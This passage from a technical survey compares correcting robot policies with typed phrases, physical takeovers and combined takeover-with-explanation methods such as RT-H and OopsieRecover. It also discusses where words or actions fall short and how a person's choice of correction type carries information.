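*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) directly compared corrections given in words with corrections given by teleoperation. The RT-H policy first predicts a short phrase for the next movement, such as "move arm forward", and then uses the phrase, the task and the camera image to choose an action. Software produced the training phrases from records of the robot's movements, so no one had to write them.

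To correct RT-H, a person presses a key and types a different phrase. The robot carries out the phrase in a way that suits the task, so "move arm left" can bring a packet of oatmeal above a bowl or fit a lid onto a jar. Afterwards, training updates how RT-H predicts phrases but leaves how it turns them into actions largely unchanged.

The comparison policy was RT-2, which uses the same underlying model but has no phrases. People corrected it by teleoperation with a virtual-reality device, and it trained with the takeover-weighting method from 2020 by Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues. Each policy received 30 corrected episodes for each of eight tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios:

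| Policy | Kind of correction | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-H | Typed phrases | 40% | 63% |
| RT-2 | Teleoperation | 25% | 13% |

The kind of correction may not explain all of this large difference. The policies started at different levels and made different mistakes, so the two sets of corrections dealt with different situations. There was also only one round of training, with 240 corrected episodes per policy. The *BC-Z* experiments, in which takeovers worked well, used far more episodes and rounds, though for more tasks. Belkhale and colleagues suggest that RT-2 got worse because it had too few corrections and because the teleoperated movements were too different from its training data. The result therefore shows that a few typed phrases can improve a policy in a setting where the same number of takeovers makes another policy worse, but not that typed corrections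 would still work better if there were thousands of each kind.

Another version of RT-H was trained on both the phrases and the robot's actions during the corrections. It improved by only 9 points, compared with 23 for phrases alone. Those actions came from the robot's own attempts to follow the phrases, so the policy was partly copying its own imperfect movements. For instance, the robot began to barely move after gripping the jar's lid.

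#### Counting the information in a phrase

RT-H's data contains more than 2,500 phrases, and choosing one of 2,500 provides at most log₂ 2,500 ≈ 11.3 bits. Each number in a robot action has 256 possible levels, or 8 bits, so the six numbers for moving and turning the hand can hold up to 48 bits. A takeover also supplies a new action at every step, while one phrase may last for many steps.

Some of the takeover's 48 bits describe a trembling hand or an awkward controller, so it doesn't necessarily convey four times as much as the phrase about what the person wants. The phrase is shorter because the policy can already move left and the phrase only has to specify when. Published information rates for speech and hand movement are also hard to compare. Speech rates usually measure how unpredictable the words or syllables are, whereas rates for hand movement measure how quickly and precisely people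 can reach a target. Neither measures how much a correction reduces a robot's uncertainty about its objective.

RT-H's phrases are also very close to actions. Typing "move arm left" steers the arm, so the experiment doesn't test whether words can teach a policy a rule or a reason. This can even be slower than teleoperation, because if the arm overshoots the bowl, the person has to type another phrase and hope that the next movement is smaller.

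*No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) combines words and actions through shared autonomy, in which the person and the robot control the arm together. But Liu and colleagues point out that the system doesn't learn from the corrections, so the person has to keep sharing control.

### Taking over and giving a reason

More recent vision-language-action models allow actions and words to be combined more closely. TakeVLA, described earlier, trains a driving model on both the expert's driving and a sentence about the mistake. In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), a person takes over a robot arm and explains why in their own words. The system turns the takeover and the explanation into a short program that can steer the policy in other scenes without changing the policy's parameters.

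Suppose a robot keeps hitting a coffee machine with a mug. A person takes over, moves the mug around the machine and returns control. The recording alone doesn't reveal whether they wanted to avoid the machine, keep the mug upright or approach the tray from the left. "Avoid the machine" settles that, but it doesn't specify which part of the machine is in the way or how close is too close. Bahety and colleagues combine the two as follows:

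1. A vision-language model uses the person's description to find the relevant objects in the image, such as the mug, the tray and the machine's steam handle. Software tracks each of them as a set of points in space.
2. The vision-language model proposes a cost based on how these points moved before and during the takeover.
3. Software checks the cost against the recording. The average cost must be higher before the takeover than during it, and must cross a threshold at some moment before the takeover.
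4. If the cost fails a check, the vision-language model revises it. After a set number of attempts, the system keeps the latest version even if it still fails.
5. In later runs, the policy proposes several action chunks when the cost is above the threshold. Software predicts how each chunk would move the points, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest cost.

The cost has the form

C = G (C_correction + λ C_task)

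where G is 1 in situations where the correction applies and 0 elsewhere, C_correction measures the fault, C_task measures how far the robot is from finishing the task, and λ sets how much the task counts. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the mug is near the machine. One chunk takes the mug straight to the tray but brushes the machine, with a correction cost of 3 and a task cost of 2, for a total of 4. Another goes around the machine, with costs of 0 and 4, for a total of 2, so the robot takes the detour. Away from the machine, G is 0 and the policy behaves as usual.

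This resembles learning from a push, except that the person's words help create the feature, so nobody has to choose it in advance. The words also make the robot less likely to learn something unintended from an accidental tilt.

#### How far the corrections carried over

The simulated experiments used the π0.5 model, with five to eight corrections for each of three tasks. HG-DAgger, trained on the same takeovers without the descriptions, improved when the robot started from the same positions as in the corrections, but not when the objects had moved or the scene was new. OopsieRecover worked in all three settings. Bahety and colleagues also reimplemented OLAF, which generally did worse than HG-DAgger because its vision-language model often chose inaccurate actions.

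On a real robot, with three to six corrections per task, OopsieRecover completed an average of 61.0% of a task's stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. Its lead over the original policy was not statistically clear when the objects had moved but the scene was the same.

In another test, which used new object positions in the coffee-mug task, OopsieRecover succeeded in 84% of 25 scenes after eight corrections. HG-DAgger succeeded in 28%, though the paper is inconsistent about how many corrections it received. In a further test, a single correction about the steam handle prevented a collision in all ten new scenes. The researchers steered the robot towards the handle each time, so the result shows that the program recognised a real danger, but not how often it would interfere when there was no danger.

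False alarms are a reasonable concern because the system sets the threshold to the lowest score in the moments before any takeover of the same kind, counting only moments when the correction applied. If the lowest scores before three takeovers were 6, 5 and 1, the threshold would be 1. One takeover by a nervous person could therefore make the robot change course much earlier from then on.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the person's words. HG-DAgger used only the takeovers, but it retrained the policy instead of steering it. VLS, another comparison method, steered the policy using only a task description that didn't mention the mistake. A direct test would remove only the person's stated reason from OopsieRecover.

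### When words are not enough

A person may know exactly how to guide a plug into a socket without being able to describe it. Force is particularly difficult to describe. Bahety and colleagues note that OopsieRecover's costs don't explicitly represent contact forces or physical properties that the cameras can't see. If the robot squeezes a paper cup too hard, a person can identify the problem by saying "more gently", but could show the right grip by holding the cup through the robot's hand.

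A verbal correction can also contain mistakes that a physical one avoids. When Belkhale and colleagues had people label a robot's movements, the labelers often misjudged the direction because of the camera angle. Someone who types "left" while watching the robot from the front may mean its right. Someone who pushes the arm moves it in the intended direction, even if they would have named the wrong one.

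The robot may also misread the scene. When Shi and colleagues used GPT-4V to issue instructions, one instruction was to release a sponge that was still mostly outside the bag. GPT-4V is now old, and OopsieRecover recognised the steam-handle problem in ten new scenes. But OopsieRecover still depends on finding and tracking the right objects, and a good description of the steam handle is useless if the software is tracking the coffee pot.

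A verbal instruction can be too broad even when the robot understands it perfectly. "Never pass over electronics" would stop an arm from putting a cup on an electronic kitchen scale, because the rule covers new cases, including some the speaker didn't think about. Pushing the arm around a laptop gives a narrower instruction, so less needs correcting if it turns out to be wrong.

### When actions are not enough

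Suppose a robot is filling bags of trail mix for two people, one of whom is allergic to peanuts. It scoops peanuts into the first bag, then uses the same scoop to put almonds into the second. Someone takes over and fetches a clean scoop. The almonds look the same on camera whichever scoop is used, and any harm would happen hours later, somewhere else.

A policy that copies the takeover might learn to change scoops after every bag, or after every nut, or only when that person is in the room. More takeovers could rule out some of these rules, but each would require the robot to make the mistake again and someone to notice it. Saying "she's allergic to peanuts" gives the reason at once. It could also help the robot avoid mistakes nobody has corrected, such as wiping the table with the same cloth, if the robot knows how traces of peanut spread.

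Forbidding something raises a similar problem. A person who never wants a robot to enter the nursery can turn it back at the door, but they might make the same movement because the floor is wet or the baby is asleep. The longer the robot then stays out without being corrected, the less evidence it gets about why it was turned back.

Most of the remarks in these experiments were about something much more immediate, such as a direction, a grasp, a position or a collision. The experiments show that words can correct visible mistakes in movement. The case for using words to explain distant consequences depends mainly on actions not conveying those consequences, and on the robot having the knowledge and skills to act on a reason.

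### Letting the person choose

If a person can either act or speak, which one they choose may itself be informative. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected its path probably thinks no available correction would have been good enough.

One experiment tested this idea in a simulated grid with a goal and some lava. A simulated person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. When every available correction led through the lava, the person usually switched the robot off. A robot that took the alternatives into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the switch. In another layout, the person corrected the path instead of switching the robot off, which was evidence that reaching the goal mattered. Using this evidence reduced the robot's regret in new layouts.

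The benefit depended on the person choosing with some care. When the simulated person chose between the two at random and the robot assumed a deliberate choice, its regret was high. Real people may choose for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. Someone carrying a child may speak because their hands are full, and someone on the phone may push the robot's arm because they can't talk to it. The robot shouldn't conclude from that push that the person had no rule in mind.

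The robot could also ask for the type of correction it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, given how much of the person's time each would take. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most useful early on, and asking people to compare two paths became more useful later. The simulations did not include language.

The experiments with real robots and simulated arms in this section fixed the type of correction in advance. Liu and colleagues had different people provide the remarks and the takeovers, Belkhale and colleagues collected phrases and teleoperation data for separate policies, Shi and colleagues allowed only speech after the initial training, and Bahety and colleagues asked for a takeover and a description together. Their results can't show when people would rather push than speak, or whether people would choose the kind of correction that helps the robot most.
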